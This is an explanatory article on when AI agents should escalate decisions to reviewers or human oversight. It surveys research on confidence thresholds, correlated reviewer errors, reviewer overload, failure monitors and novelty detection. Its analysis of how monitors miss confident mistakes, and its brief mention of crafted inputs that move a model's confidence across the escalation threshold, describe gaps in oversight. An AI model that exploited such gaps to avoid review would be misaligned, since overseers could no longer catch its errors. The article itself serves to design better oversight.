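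The evidence is thin, because the test had only five tasks with 20 model calls in total. Liu and colleagues also projected their savings for computer-use agents instead of measuring them. The threshold probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. The 100% figure is for an agent with notes from earlier work. On the five listed questions, those notes raised the small model's scores to at least 0.95, enough to pass either threshold.

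Some of the low scores were justified, too. Without notes, the small model scored 0.83 when asked who the user's team lead was, although it had no access to that information. A larger model without the notes would have lacked it too, so escalating the question would have added cost without producing the answer.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Deferral*, found that people can also craft inputs that move a model's confidence across the threshold.

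### Reviewers that repeat the mistake

A second model is a weak safeguard if it tends to fail on the same cases as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

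Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also did, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Upgrading both the fast policy and the reviewer may therefore reduce the number of mistakes each makes while increasing the proportion they have in common.

Some of this agreement comes from the questions, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even higher agreement, with models that got a question wrong choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Adding reviewers and taking a vote can therefore be less accurate than relying on one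 good model.

Agreement on wrong answers doesn't directly measure how many mistakes a reviewer would miss. Suppose the fast policy makes 100 mistakes and the reviewer is also wrong on 40 of those cases. Escalating all 100 corrects the other 60. In 16 of the 40, the reviewer gives a different wrong answer, so a system that compares the two answers could flag the case for a further check. In the remaining 24, both give the same wrong answer, so the reviewer appears to confirm the decision.

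How much a reviewer can correct also depends on how confident the fast policy was. In the data from Li and colleagues, JEV made 96 mistakes on items where its confidence was below 0.6, and GPT-6 was right on 63 of them. At a confidence of 1, the two judges were both right or both wrong on all but 2 of 2,332 items. JEV made about 50 mistakes there, so GPT-6 could have corrected at most two. Some of those apparent mistakes are probably labeling errors.

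Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found a similar pattern when they compared JEV with three low-priced language models on 5,003 judgments that people had also made. On the items where JEV was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Even with the best thresholds chosen in hindsight, a cascade from JEV to one of these models was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge. With more expensive reviewers, the largest gain was 1.7 points. On most of the graded scales, JEV and the language models all gave lower marks than the human raters, so some of the shared errors may reflect a stricter standard.

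If the shop raises the threshold to catch confident mistakes, it may therefore pay for many reviews that change nothing. Suppose false claims become more convincing, and the refund agent gets wrong 60 of the 200 requests it scores at 0.95. Reviewing all 200 costs $800, so the reviewer has to correct at least 20 mistakes to cover the cost. A reviewer who accepts most of the same false claims might correct only 10, and the shop would lose $400. Reviewers can do better if they check something the agent can't, such as the courier's record of the parcel's weight.

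A reviewer that produces its answers differently from the fast policy may share fewer of its mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing their replies to the same open-ended prompts. Replies with patterns in common take up less space when compressed together. After adjusting for length and character mix, they found that pairs of models with less in common shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. The relationship was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22. Groups of five models chosen for this kind of diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

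### More cases than reviewers can handle

If the refund desk's escalation rate rises from 15% to 30%, staff receive 300 cases a day but can review only 200. The backlog grows by 100 cases a day, so after five days 500 customers are waiting, and a new case joins a queue that will take staff two and a half days to work through. If the rate then returns to 15%, staff can clear only 50 backlogged cases a day, so they need ten days to clear them all.

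To avoid a backlog, the shop can let the agent decide the 100 least doubtful cases, or staff can spend a third less time on each review. Suppose the agent would get 20% of those 100 cases wrong. Its 20 mistakes and the reviewers' 10 would cost $1,200 a day. If hurried reviewers get 15% of cases wrong instead of 5%, they would make 45 mistakes, which would cost $1,800 a day. Hurrying is cheaper only if the reviewers' error rate stays below 10%.

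*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output when mistakes have serious consequences, states that proper review is possible only if V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of cases, L is the time a proper review takes, and C is the reviewer time available. When this condition fails, some cases go unreviewed or each gets less attention. According to the paper, reviewers with less time per case become more lenient and less reliable.

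It also points out that an organisation sees only the mistakes its reviewers catch. Suppose the agent is wrong on 90 of the 300 escalated cases. Careful reviewers catch 75 of these mistakes, but hurried reviewers catch only 45. When reviewers are hurried, the shop's records show fewer corrections, which a manager could take as a sign that the agent has improved.

Reviewers have limited attention as well as limited time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how reviewers who trust an automated system too much stop forming their own view of a case, and how repeated approval requests wear down their attention. Eventually they may lose the skills to spot a mistake. A threshold that sends them a stream of correct decisions adds to this risk, because approving without looking nearly always gives the right result.

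Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires, using 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing software or deleting files. A program scored the risk of each action, and those above a threshold went to the reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews. After that, the chance of catching one fell by 2 percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%.

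| Reviews before tiring | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was less safe than escalating about two thirds of the actions. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, which Turan didn't test on people. The percentages are high partly because many of the actions were deliberately hard to classify.

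The simulation exposes a gap in the break-even calculation, which treats the reviewer's error rate as fixed. If that rate rises with the number of reviews, each extra review also makes mistakes more likely on later cases. The shop should then set a lower threshold than the calculation gives.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis had a similar problem on December 20, 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it's safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation created a backlog.

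Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission in a filing that some traffic signals had failed by noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 PM, requests rose well above their usual level and remote workers took longer to answer. Because the cars wait for a reply, some stayed at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 PM.

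Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says traffic and other drivers caused some of the stops, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals.

Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one worker for every 43 cars. This level of staffing relies on cars needing help at different times, but a power cut gives many cars the same reason to ask at once. A refund desk that leaves 25 review slots free for random variation would be just as unprepared for a shift that makes hundreds of requests doubtful at the same time.

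The overload also delayed calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records 31 calls from the city's emergency dispatchers, including one that lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, although the agency doesn't say whether the car was waiting for a confirmation. At a city hearing in March, Waymo blamed the surge in requests for the slow responses and the hotline delays. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, the company declined to say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

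Waymo doesn't say whether a numerical threshold triggers the requests. It introduced them as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. A delay also did more harm than at a refund desk, because a car waiting at a junction blocks everyone behind it. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also now tell its cars that an area has lost power, so they request confirmation less often.

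## Escalation during a long task

To handle a request, a refund agent finds the order, reads the courier's record, applies the refund policy, sends the money and closes the case. It could call a reviewer at any of these steps, so the shop has to decide when to escalate as well as whether to.

### Early mistakes and irreversible actions

Suppose a customer has bought the same headphones twice and wants a refund on one pair. The agent isn't sure which order the customer means and opens the wrong one. The courier's record for that order shows a failed delivery, for which the policy clearly allows a refund, so the agent applies the policy with a confidence score of 0.98 and sends the money. Only the first step was doubtful, and the later scores are high because each later step was right for the order the agent had opened.

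Calling a reviewer at the first step would have replaced a $40 loss with an average cost of $6. After the payment, staff may be able to recover only one wrong refund in ten, so a review at that point would recover $4 on average, even when the refund is known to be wrong. That is no more than the review costs.

Lin and colleagues think the main difficulty with agents' mistakes is that they happen early, the agent is confident about them, and by the time anyone checks the final answer it is too late to reverse them. But *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a paper on when agents should put questions to users, points out that an agent that asks at the first sign of doubt may ask for something it could have worked out from information a few steps later. The courier's record, for example, might have shown which pair the customer meant.

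Scores for single steps are also a poor guide to whether the whole task is right. Suppose a refund takes ten steps and the agent is right on 98% of each. If its mistakes are independent, 82% of refunds have no mistakes. That rises to 98% if the mistakes all fall on the same few refunds, and drops to 80% if no refund has more than one. A score of 0.98 at every step is perfectly calibrated in all three cases, but the agent meets the shop's threshold of 0.85 for a whole refund only when its mistakes fall on the same refunds.

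Lin and colleagues measured calibration at several points during tasks of up to 50 steps, using four models. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently outperform a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all the points also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task.

### A rule for handing over early

In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh derives a rule for an agent that can hand its task to a reviewer partway through. After each step, a separate model trained on past runs with known outcomes updates b, the agent's estimated chance of finishing correctly. Let q be the reviewer's chance of being right, E the cost of escalating, L the cost of an error, and R the cost of the agent's remaining steps.

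The comparison is the refund desk's break-even calculation, except that letting the agent finish now also costs R. Escalation is cheaper when

b < q − E/L + R/L.

When no steps remain, this gives the refund desk's usual threshold of 0.95 − 4/40 = 0.85. If ten steps remain and each costs 20 cents in computing, R is $2 and the threshold rises to 0.90. At a belief of 0.88, finishing would then cost an average of $6.80 and escalating $6, so the agent should escalate. With only two steps left at the same belief, finishing would cost an average of $5.20, so the agent should continue.

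The rule leaves out a third choice, taking one more step before deciding. Suppose the agent's next step is to read the courier's record, which has an 80% chance of raising the agent's belief from 0.88 to 0.96 and a 20% chance of lowering it to 0.56. If the agent reads the record, then finishes in the first case and escalates in the second, the average cost is $4.12. Under the rule, the agent escalates at once, which costs $6.

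Shaikh measured this effect in a 40-step simulation. The agent succeeded on 60% of cases and the reviewer on 90%. The penalties were 1 for an error, 0.15 for an escalation and 0.002 for each step, so the rule's threshold fell from 0.828 at the first step to 0.75 at the last. The optimal policy accounts for the value of waiting, and its threshold stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step, when it jumped to 0.75.

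| Policy | Escalated | Accuracy | Average cost of steps and escalations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | 0% | 60.1% | 0.080 |
| Always escalate | 100% | 90.1% | 0.150 |
| Simple rule | 68% | 93.4% | 0.129 |
| Optimal policy | 40% | 96.0% | 0.111 |

The simple rule handed over 62% of cases at the first step, before the agent had learned much about them. Both rules were more accurate than the reviewer alone, but Shaikh attributes this to the simplifying assumption that the simulated reviewer does equally well on easy and hard cases.

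Another simplification, which matters more for refunds, is that the reviewer in the simulation is just as useful at step 40 as at step 1, so waiting only wastes computing time. At the refund desk, waiting does little harm until the agent sends the money, but is very expensive afterwards. The step before the payment is therefore like the simulation's last step, and the shop should apply its full threshold there, even if the agent has more work to do after paying.

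The rule also works only if the belief that the agent will succeed falls when the agent is failing. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing cases look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37%.

Shaikh then tested early handover on 257 programming tasks, using a fixed threshold instead of either rule. Alone, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 62.3% of the tasks, and its reviewer, with 7 billion, solved 80.9%. Handing over as soon as the belief fell below 0.5 solved 74.7%. The agent escalated 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer. Waiting for complete answers took 43% more generated text to reach about the same accuracy. The difference in cost would probably be smaller, because text from the larger model is more expensive.

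The belief's AUROC was 0.51 near the start of an answer, about the same as guessing, and 0.76 at the end. An agent that hands over early saves the most work but has the least evidence that it needs help.

### The coin and the right wall

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether confidence would prompt an agent to ask for help in time. The agent trained on levels of the video game CoinRun where the coin was always at the far right, then played test levels where the coin could be anywhere. Agents trained this way are known to keep running to the end of a level after researchers move the coin.

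The reviewer was a second agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the reviewer chose the next action, and then the first agent took over again. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and any other ending earned none.

The researchers first tried five scores based on how the agent weighted its possible actions, including the highest probability and the entropy. They set the thresholds at percentiles of each score on the training levels, then ran each method on 1,000 test levels. The share of steps on which the agent asked for help was very close to the chosen percentile, so moving the coin had not made the agent noticeably less confident overall.

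The agent earned more points when any of the five scores triggered escalation than it did alone, and no score was significantly better than the others. But the agent escalated mostly at the right wall, after it had already passed the coin. It rarely escalated when it met the coin in the middle of a level, which was the difference from training. Trinh and colleagues suggest that its uncertainty rose only when the level failed to end as expected.

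They next tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector. It learns a small sphere that encloses its representations of normal inputs, and treats distance from the centre as a sign that an input is unusual. One version used the game's images and the other used the agent's internal features, taken from the network's second-to-last layer. The feature version did clearly better than the five action scores, while the image version did only slightly better.

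Asking at random, with the same probability at every step, beat all five action scores and roughly tied with the anomaly detector. Trinh and colleagues suspect that this worked because it spread the requests across the level, so some came before the agent reached the coin. The action scores triggered most of their requests at the wall.

### What the agent's features left out

To find out how much better a trigger could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies directly on the test levels to choose, at each step, whether the agent or the reviewer should act. One policy used the game's image as input, and the other used only the agent's internal features. Both did far better than every other method and also beat the reviewer playing alone. Neither could be used in practice, because both were trained on levels that are supposed to be new to the trigger.

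The policy that took images as input called for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was on the screen and never when it wasn't. The policy that took internal features as input called for help more often without the coin on the screen (13.4% of steps) than with it (6.1%). It tended to call for help near ledges. Many coins in the test levels sat on ledges, so this was a good strategy for a policy that couldn't detect coins.

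Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin. In training, running right always led to the coin, so the agent never needed to recognise it. If they are correct, no score computed from those features could have prompted the agent to ask when the coin appeared. The refund agent that ignores warehouse codes has the same problem.

This evidence is indirect, though. The policy with internal features might have relied on ledges because that worked well enough, even if the features contained some information about the coin. Training a classifier to detect the coin from the same features would be a more direct test. The experiment also covers only one game and one training method.

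### Nineteen environments

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) extended the experiment to 19 environments: three grid mazes, 11 video games and five robot-arm tasks. They compared 23 methods and trained and tested more than 2,600 policies. At every step, a policy chose whether the fast policy or an expert should act, and each expert step reduced the final score. The right size for this penalty depends on the application, so the researchers averaged the results over a range of penalties.

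The fast policy had never worked with the expert before the test, so the researchers needed another way to choose thresholds. They trained a deliberately weak copy of the fast policy on only a few tasks, then let it call the original fast policy for help on the training tasks. They used the threshold that worked best for this pair to decide when the original fast policy should call the expert. A method tuned this way performed best in 14 of the 19 environments, while a fixed rule, such as tossing a coin at every step, performed best in the other five.

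No method came first in more than three environments. Asking at random, with the probability tuned on the practice pair, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. An engineer therefore can't choose a trigger based on which one performed best elsewhere.

Tuning the thresholds better would not have helped much. When Danesh and colleagues chose thresholds using the real test tasks and expert, performance improved little in most environments. It improved substantially in ten environments when they replaced the triggers with policies trained on the test tasks. The main weakness was that the triggers reduced each situation to one number and compared it with a threshold.

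In 15 of the 19 environments, the policies trained on the test tasks did better when they received the raw observations than when they saw only the fast policy's internal features or action probabilities. This supports the explanation of the CoinRun result: an agent trained to work alone may not keep the information needed to decide when to ask for help.

As a group, simple confidence scores still significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, and they take almost no computation. Danesh and colleagues recommend them when a shift mainly affects how well the agent acts rather than what its surroundings look like.

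But beating Deep SVDD means little when random requests were also competitive. The kind of shift matters too. In these experiments, the new CoinRun levels differed in difficulty, whereas Trinh and colleagues had moved the coin. An agent may well become less confident on a hard level, but having the wrong goal gives it no reason to. The researchers also left out environments where they couldn't build a suitable practice pair, and all their experts were programs, which don't get tired or distracted.

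### Accurate predictions and harmful interruptions

Research on language-model agents in 2026 has found a similar gap between detecting a problem and helping to fix it. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict from an agent's latest steps whether the agent would fail. Its predictions had an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it had not seen. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to its instructions.

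On questions that required combining several facts, an agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 64.0% of the time without these interruptions and at most 38.5% of the time with them. Two other agents gained nothing from the interruptions. On a set of general assistant tasks, interruptions lowered the success of all three agents.

An interruption can rescue a run that would have failed, but it can also spoil one that would have succeeded. Let p be the share of runs that fail without interruptions, r the share of those that interruptions rescue, and d the share of successful runs that they spoil. The change in the success rate is pr − (1 − p)d, which is positive only when

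p > d/(r + d).

In a trial on 50 simulated household tasks, interruptions rescued 12% of failing runs and spoiled 56% of successful ones. Interrupting would therefore raise the overall success rate only if more than 82% of runs would fail without it. About 89% did, and in the full test the largest statistically significant gain was from a 5.8% success rate to 8.6%. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a trial before switching on any automatic intervention.

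In these experiments, the failing agent had to use the second chance or the warning itself, without a stronger model or person taking over, so the results may understate the benefit of escalating to a good reviewer. The formula still applies when a good reviewer takes over, because a reviewer who starts halfway through can also misunderstand the work so far.

Many interruptions are unnecessary because agents often correct themselves. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 mistakes by agents using websites and office software, and found that the agents fixed 725 of them without help. Half of these corrections took at most two steps on one group of tasks and at most three on the other, though the slowest took 78. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 65.9% of its mistakes on desktop tasks, compared with 45.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

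Waiting a few steps is therefore often sensible, unless the agent is about to do something irreversible. Typing a destination into the wrong box on a travel site does little harm, but a reviewer needs to catch a refund to the wrong account before the agent sends it. Agents also rarely succeeded when they fixed only some of their mistakes. They completed 18.0% of those tasks, about the same as when they fixed none, compared with 60.0% when they fixed all of them. Duan and colleagues didn't test any interventions, so their results don't show how many of the remaining mistakes a reviewer would have corrected.

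A monitor with a high AUROC may also be unable to detect when a run starts to fail. Suppose half of all refund requests are so easy that the agent always succeeds and half are so hard that it always fails. A monitor that identifies the hard requests has a perfect AUROC without using any information about the agent's actions. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore compares successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a paper on coding agents, recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) assess robot monitors on how soon they detect a failure and how often they raise false alarms.

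### The same risk, different actions

A high risk of failure can mean that the agent needs help or that nobody can complete the task. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how often each is true. They stopped agents partway through simulated household tasks, then ran three continuations from the same point, in which the agent carried on, an expert took over, or the system quit. They scored a failed task lower than quitting.

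Among the points where the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was the best choice at 46% and quitting was the best choice at 48%. The two kinds of point were mixed at every level of risk, so no threshold could separate them. Platt scaling cut the calibration error of the agent's confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006, but decisions based on the score were no better.

Zhang and colleagues trained two monitors with the same inputs and learning method, one to predict failure and the other to predict how well a handover would turn out. The handover monitor led to much better decisions. On average, they scored 0.09 below the best available action, compared with 0.51 for decisions based on the failure monitor.

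They then tested escalation live on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the reviewer. A system that escalated on predicted failure handed over 48% of tasks and completed 37%. One trained on the results of past handovers handed over 35% and completed 45%. When every task was handed over at the start, 40% were completed. Both trained systems could also quit, and Zhang and colleagues don't know how much of the improvement came from quitting at better times.

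The advantage was much smaller elsewhere. Training on handover results reduced the shortfall by 0.076 on simulated science experiments and by 0.029 on mathematics problems. It produced no detectable improvement on questions that combine several facts. In the mathematics and multi-fact tests, the "reviewer" was the same model checking its own answer, so it may have had too little to add for it to matter when it was called.

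### The step where help works

In *From Uncertainty to Action* (October 2026), Li, Duan and colleagues looked for the best moment to step in. They recorded 1,864 runs by two agents, based on Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 35B, which operated simulated apps, did household tasks and shopped online. For every step except the last, they replayed the run up to that step, gave the agent one piece of help, and let it finish. Repeating this with four kinds of help produced about 82,000 alternative endings.

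The four kinds were a prompt to reflect on the goal, criticism from a checker, advice based on past failures, and a next action chosen by a stronger model. Only the last resembles escalation, and even then the agent resumed control after one step.

The researchers computed 14 uncertainty scores at each step. On the tasks with simulated apps, they ranked the scores by how well each separated failed runs from successful ones, and again by how well each picked out the steps in a failed run where help improved the result. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.12 for Gemma and −0.41 for Qwen. The best failure detectors were therefore no better than the other scores at finding those steps, and for Qwen they tended to be worse.

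The score P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its own step was right. For Qwen, P(True) detected failed runs worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.44. It was still the most consistent guide to where help would work, though its typical correlation with the benefit of help across the steps of a failed run was only 0.15.

Finding the agent's first mistake doesn't solve the problem either. In runs that help could have saved, the first step judged wrong usually came in the last third, while help was most useful in the middle. Help also gained less at steps judged wrong than at steps judged right. In earlier work, Piatrashyn and colleagues chose the score for their household agent by how well it identified wrong steps. They used GPT-5.2 to label 2,411 steps and found that uncertainty about the chosen action was a better signal than uncertainty in the reasoning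 before it. Judging by the later results, a score that identifies wrong steps well can still trigger a call to the larger model at the wrong time.

Every kind of help lowered the average result when Li and colleagues stepped in at a random point of a run that would have succeeded without it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the drop was as large as 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen.

They used the alternative endings to train a monitor, VoS, that combines all 14 scores to predict how much the result would improve with help at each step. VoS intervenes only when the predicted improvement exceeds a threshold, which they set to limit how many successful runs it disturbs. It improved on the unaided agent in all 12 combinations of agent, task type and timing, by an average of 7.8 percentage points, and beat the best of five earlier triggers in 11 of them.

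The monitor's training signal mattered here too. With Gemma on the simulated apps, the agent completed 69.0% of tasks without help. This rose to 69.3% with a version of VoS trained to predict failure, 71.6% with one trained to find wrong steps, and 73.4% with the one trained on the measured benefit of help.

These three figures come from a setting in which the monitor examines a finished run, returns the agent to a step the monitor chooses, and lets it continue from there. On household tasks, going back raised Qwen's success rate from 52.5% to 78.4%, while stepping in during the run raised it to 71.1%. A refund desk can go back this way only while the agent's work is still a draft. If the agent prepares the payment and a separate system releases it later, a reviewer can still return to the step where the agent opened the wrong order before the release.

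Training such a monitor takes many replays, and Li and colleagues needed new replays for each agent, task type and kind of help. The shop would have to run the replays in a test copy of its systems, because replaying live cases would send real payments.

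## Ways to keep escalation working under shift

The refund desk can add several safeguards to its threshold, each of which helps with some changes but does little about others. It can escalate requests that look unfamiliar, set the threshold using deliberately altered cases, adjust a conformal cutoff as conditions change, or have staff audit a random sample of the decisions it accepts.

| Change at the shop | Novelty check | Altered cases | Reweighted past cases | Random audits |
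|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about downloadable games begin | Usually helps | Help if the shop thought of games | No past cases to reweight | Help |
| Gifts rise from a fifth of requests to half | Little help | Little help | Helps | Help |
| False claims read like honest ones | Little help | Help if the shop wrote similar claims | No help | Help if auditors can spot them |
| The return window shrinks to 14 days | No help | Little help | No help | Help |

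### Checking for unfamiliar inputs

A novelty check scores how different a new case is from past ones. Some checks use the distance-based methods described earlier, and others estimate how common similar inputs were in the past (their density). If the score passes a limit, the system escalates the case, so a licence-key claim can reach a reviewer even when the agent is confident about it.

The shop can set the limit as a quantile of past novelty scores, as it can for confidence. If the check flags 2% of familiar requests, it escalates about 17 of the 850 that the agent would otherwise keep each day. That leaves about 33 of the desk's 50 spare review slots for unfamiliar requests.

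*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) measures novelty with two neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to copy its outputs on observations from successful robot runs. The copy is less accurate on unfamiliar observations, so the gap between the two outputs serves as the novelty score. The system adds up the scores over a short period, because a robot can often cope with one odd observation but not with a long series of them.

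The FIPER system raises an alarm only when the scene's novelty and the uncertainty about the robot's next actions are both high. Robots can handle many scenes they have never met, so an alarm based on novelty alone would interrupt runs that were going well. At the refund desk, however, requiring both signals would catch no claims that the confidence threshold misses. Suppose 40 game claims arrive in a day and the agent scores 30 of them above the 0.85 threshold. Escalating on either low confidence or novelty sends all 40 to review, while requiring both sends at most the 10 that the threshold alone would send.

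A novelty check also depends on its inputs. If the shop computes novelty from the agent's internal features, final-sale headphones from the new warehouse look like any other headphones, because the agent ignores warehouse codes. Raw order records include the code, but they also include every harmless change, such as a new brand. Novelty detectors have a mixed record, and the one Danesh and colleagues tested often did worse than plain confidence.

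### Why no novelty check works for every shift

Better engineering can't produce a novelty check that works everywhere. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) prove in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that if a detector learns only from familiar inputs, there are some combinations of familiar and novel inputs for which its error rate won't approach that of the best available rule, however many examples it sees. This holds for any detector that can learn more than one rule for what to flag.

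The difficulty comes from inputs that could be either familiar or novel. Suppose 20% of honest requests report an empty parcel, and a gang starts sending false claims with the same wording, which make up a share s of all requests. A detector that accepts every empty-parcel claim is wrong on that share, while one that flags them all is wrong on the honest claims, which are 0.2 × (1 − s) of all requests. Accepting produces fewer errors when s is below one sixth, and flagging does when s is above it. A detector trained only on honest requests has no data for estimating s, so whichever rule it uses will be the worse one for some values of s.

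Fang and colleagues also prove that detection can fail when familiar and novel inputs don't overlap. A detector learns from a finite number of past requests, which can't settle whether an unfamiliar request fills a gap between them or belongs to something new. For detectors built from fully connected neural networks, learning succeeds in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to AUROC, so ranking inputs by novelty instead of choosing a fixed limit doesn't avoid the problem.

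Detection becomes possible with stronger assumptions. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that it is possible if every novel input is more than some known distance from every familiar one. The detector can then accept any input within that distance of a past example and flag the rest. It never accepts a novel input, and it flags fewer familiar ones as it collects examples. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, an engineer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. They also show that without such assumptions, detection can fail even when novel and familiar inputs don't overlap and the detector may use any rule.

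Licence-key claims probably meet the distance assumption because they have little in common with parcel claims, but fraudulent claims don't, because fraudsters try to write requests that resemble honest ones. Final-sale headphones are also very close to ordinary ones, unless the shop's distance measure weights the warehouse code heavily.

Fang and colleagues conclude that engineers should design different detectors for different settings rather than expect one to work everywhere. A team that can name the changes it expects can also create examples of them.

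### Calibrating on altered cases

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati et al., 2026) took this approach with robots that follow written instructions. It builds on SAFE, an existing method in which a small network scores the risk of failure at each step from the robot policy's internal state. SAFE raises an alarm when the score exceeds a limit that varies over the course of the task. Engineers set the limit by conformal prediction on successful runs, so it is reliable only if those runs resemble those in deployment.

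The researchers added irrelevant objects to the original tasks, cluttered the background and reworded the instructions. They ran the robot again under each change, because a change can affect what the robot does and whether it succeeds. Their method, SAFECAST, uses these extra runs to train the risk score and set the limit.

The tests used three robot policies, π0, π0-FAST and OpenVLA. Those on a real robot included new objects, new tasks, different lighting and changed starting positions. The table shows F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of failures caught) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Each figure for SAFE and SAFECAST is an average over nine settings of the limit.

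| Test | Always predict failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Real robot, π0 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Real robot, π0-FAST | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST scored higher than SAFE in all four tests. But with π0 on the real robot, predicting failure every time gave an F1 score of 0.73, higher than either detector's. Predicting failure every time has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of runs that fail, so this score implies that about 58% of the runs failed. The detectors did worse mainly because they missed failures. SAFE scored 0.17 and SAFECAST 0.30 at the setting with the fewest alarms, and 0.59 and 0.67 at the most sensitive setting.

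Predicting failure every time is useless as a trigger because it sends every run to a person. F1 doesn't count successful runs that are correctly left alone, so it makes this policy look better than it is. Even so, the comparison shows that SAFECAST's 0.54 is weak, though it is a third higher than SAFE's score.

The AUC figures for the same robot are 0.26 for SAFE and 0.38 for SAFECAST. They don't show whether either detector beat chance, because they closely match the area over only the false-alarm rates that the nine settings reached. Random guessing normally scores 0.5 on a full AUC, which covers every false-alarm rate from 0 to 1, but it scores less over part of that range. If the settings gave rates from 0.05 to 0.65, for example, guessing would score 0.21. A detector can also score higher partly because its settings cover a wider range.

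With π0 on the real robot, using altered runs only to train the risk score raised F1 more (0.58) than using them only to set the limit (0.45). A risk score trained in simulation and calibrated on altered real runs beat one that used only real runs, at 0.52 against 0.48. Adding further alterations, such as changes of lighting and table texture, generally gave worse results than using only distracting objects and reworded instructions.

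The shop could ask testers to write convincing false claims, or have a language model rewrite old false claims in the style of honest customers. Either way, it would already know the claims were false. If the agent scored many of them at 0.95, the shop would find by sweeping the threshold that 0.85 was too low. It would also need to choose how many of these claims to include in the calibration set, since a set that is half fraud gives too high a threshold for a month with little fraud.

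Someone has to think of each alteration in advance, and a tester working on parcel claims would have had no reason to think of one about licence keys. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their detector may fail on changes unlike those they created, and that the method doesn't restore conformal prediction's formal guarantee.

### Reweighting past cases

Some conformal methods do keep a guarantee under particular kinds of shift. In 2019, Tibshirani and colleagues proposed weighted conformal prediction, which gives more weight to past cases of the kinds that have become more common. The weight of a case with input x is

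w(x) = how common x is now / how common x was in the calibration set.

The cutoff is then the lowest misfit s for which

total weight of past cases with misfit up to s ≥ (1 − α) × (total weight of all past cases + weight of the new case).

As before, α is the chosen error level. If every weight is 1, this is the standard conformal rule.

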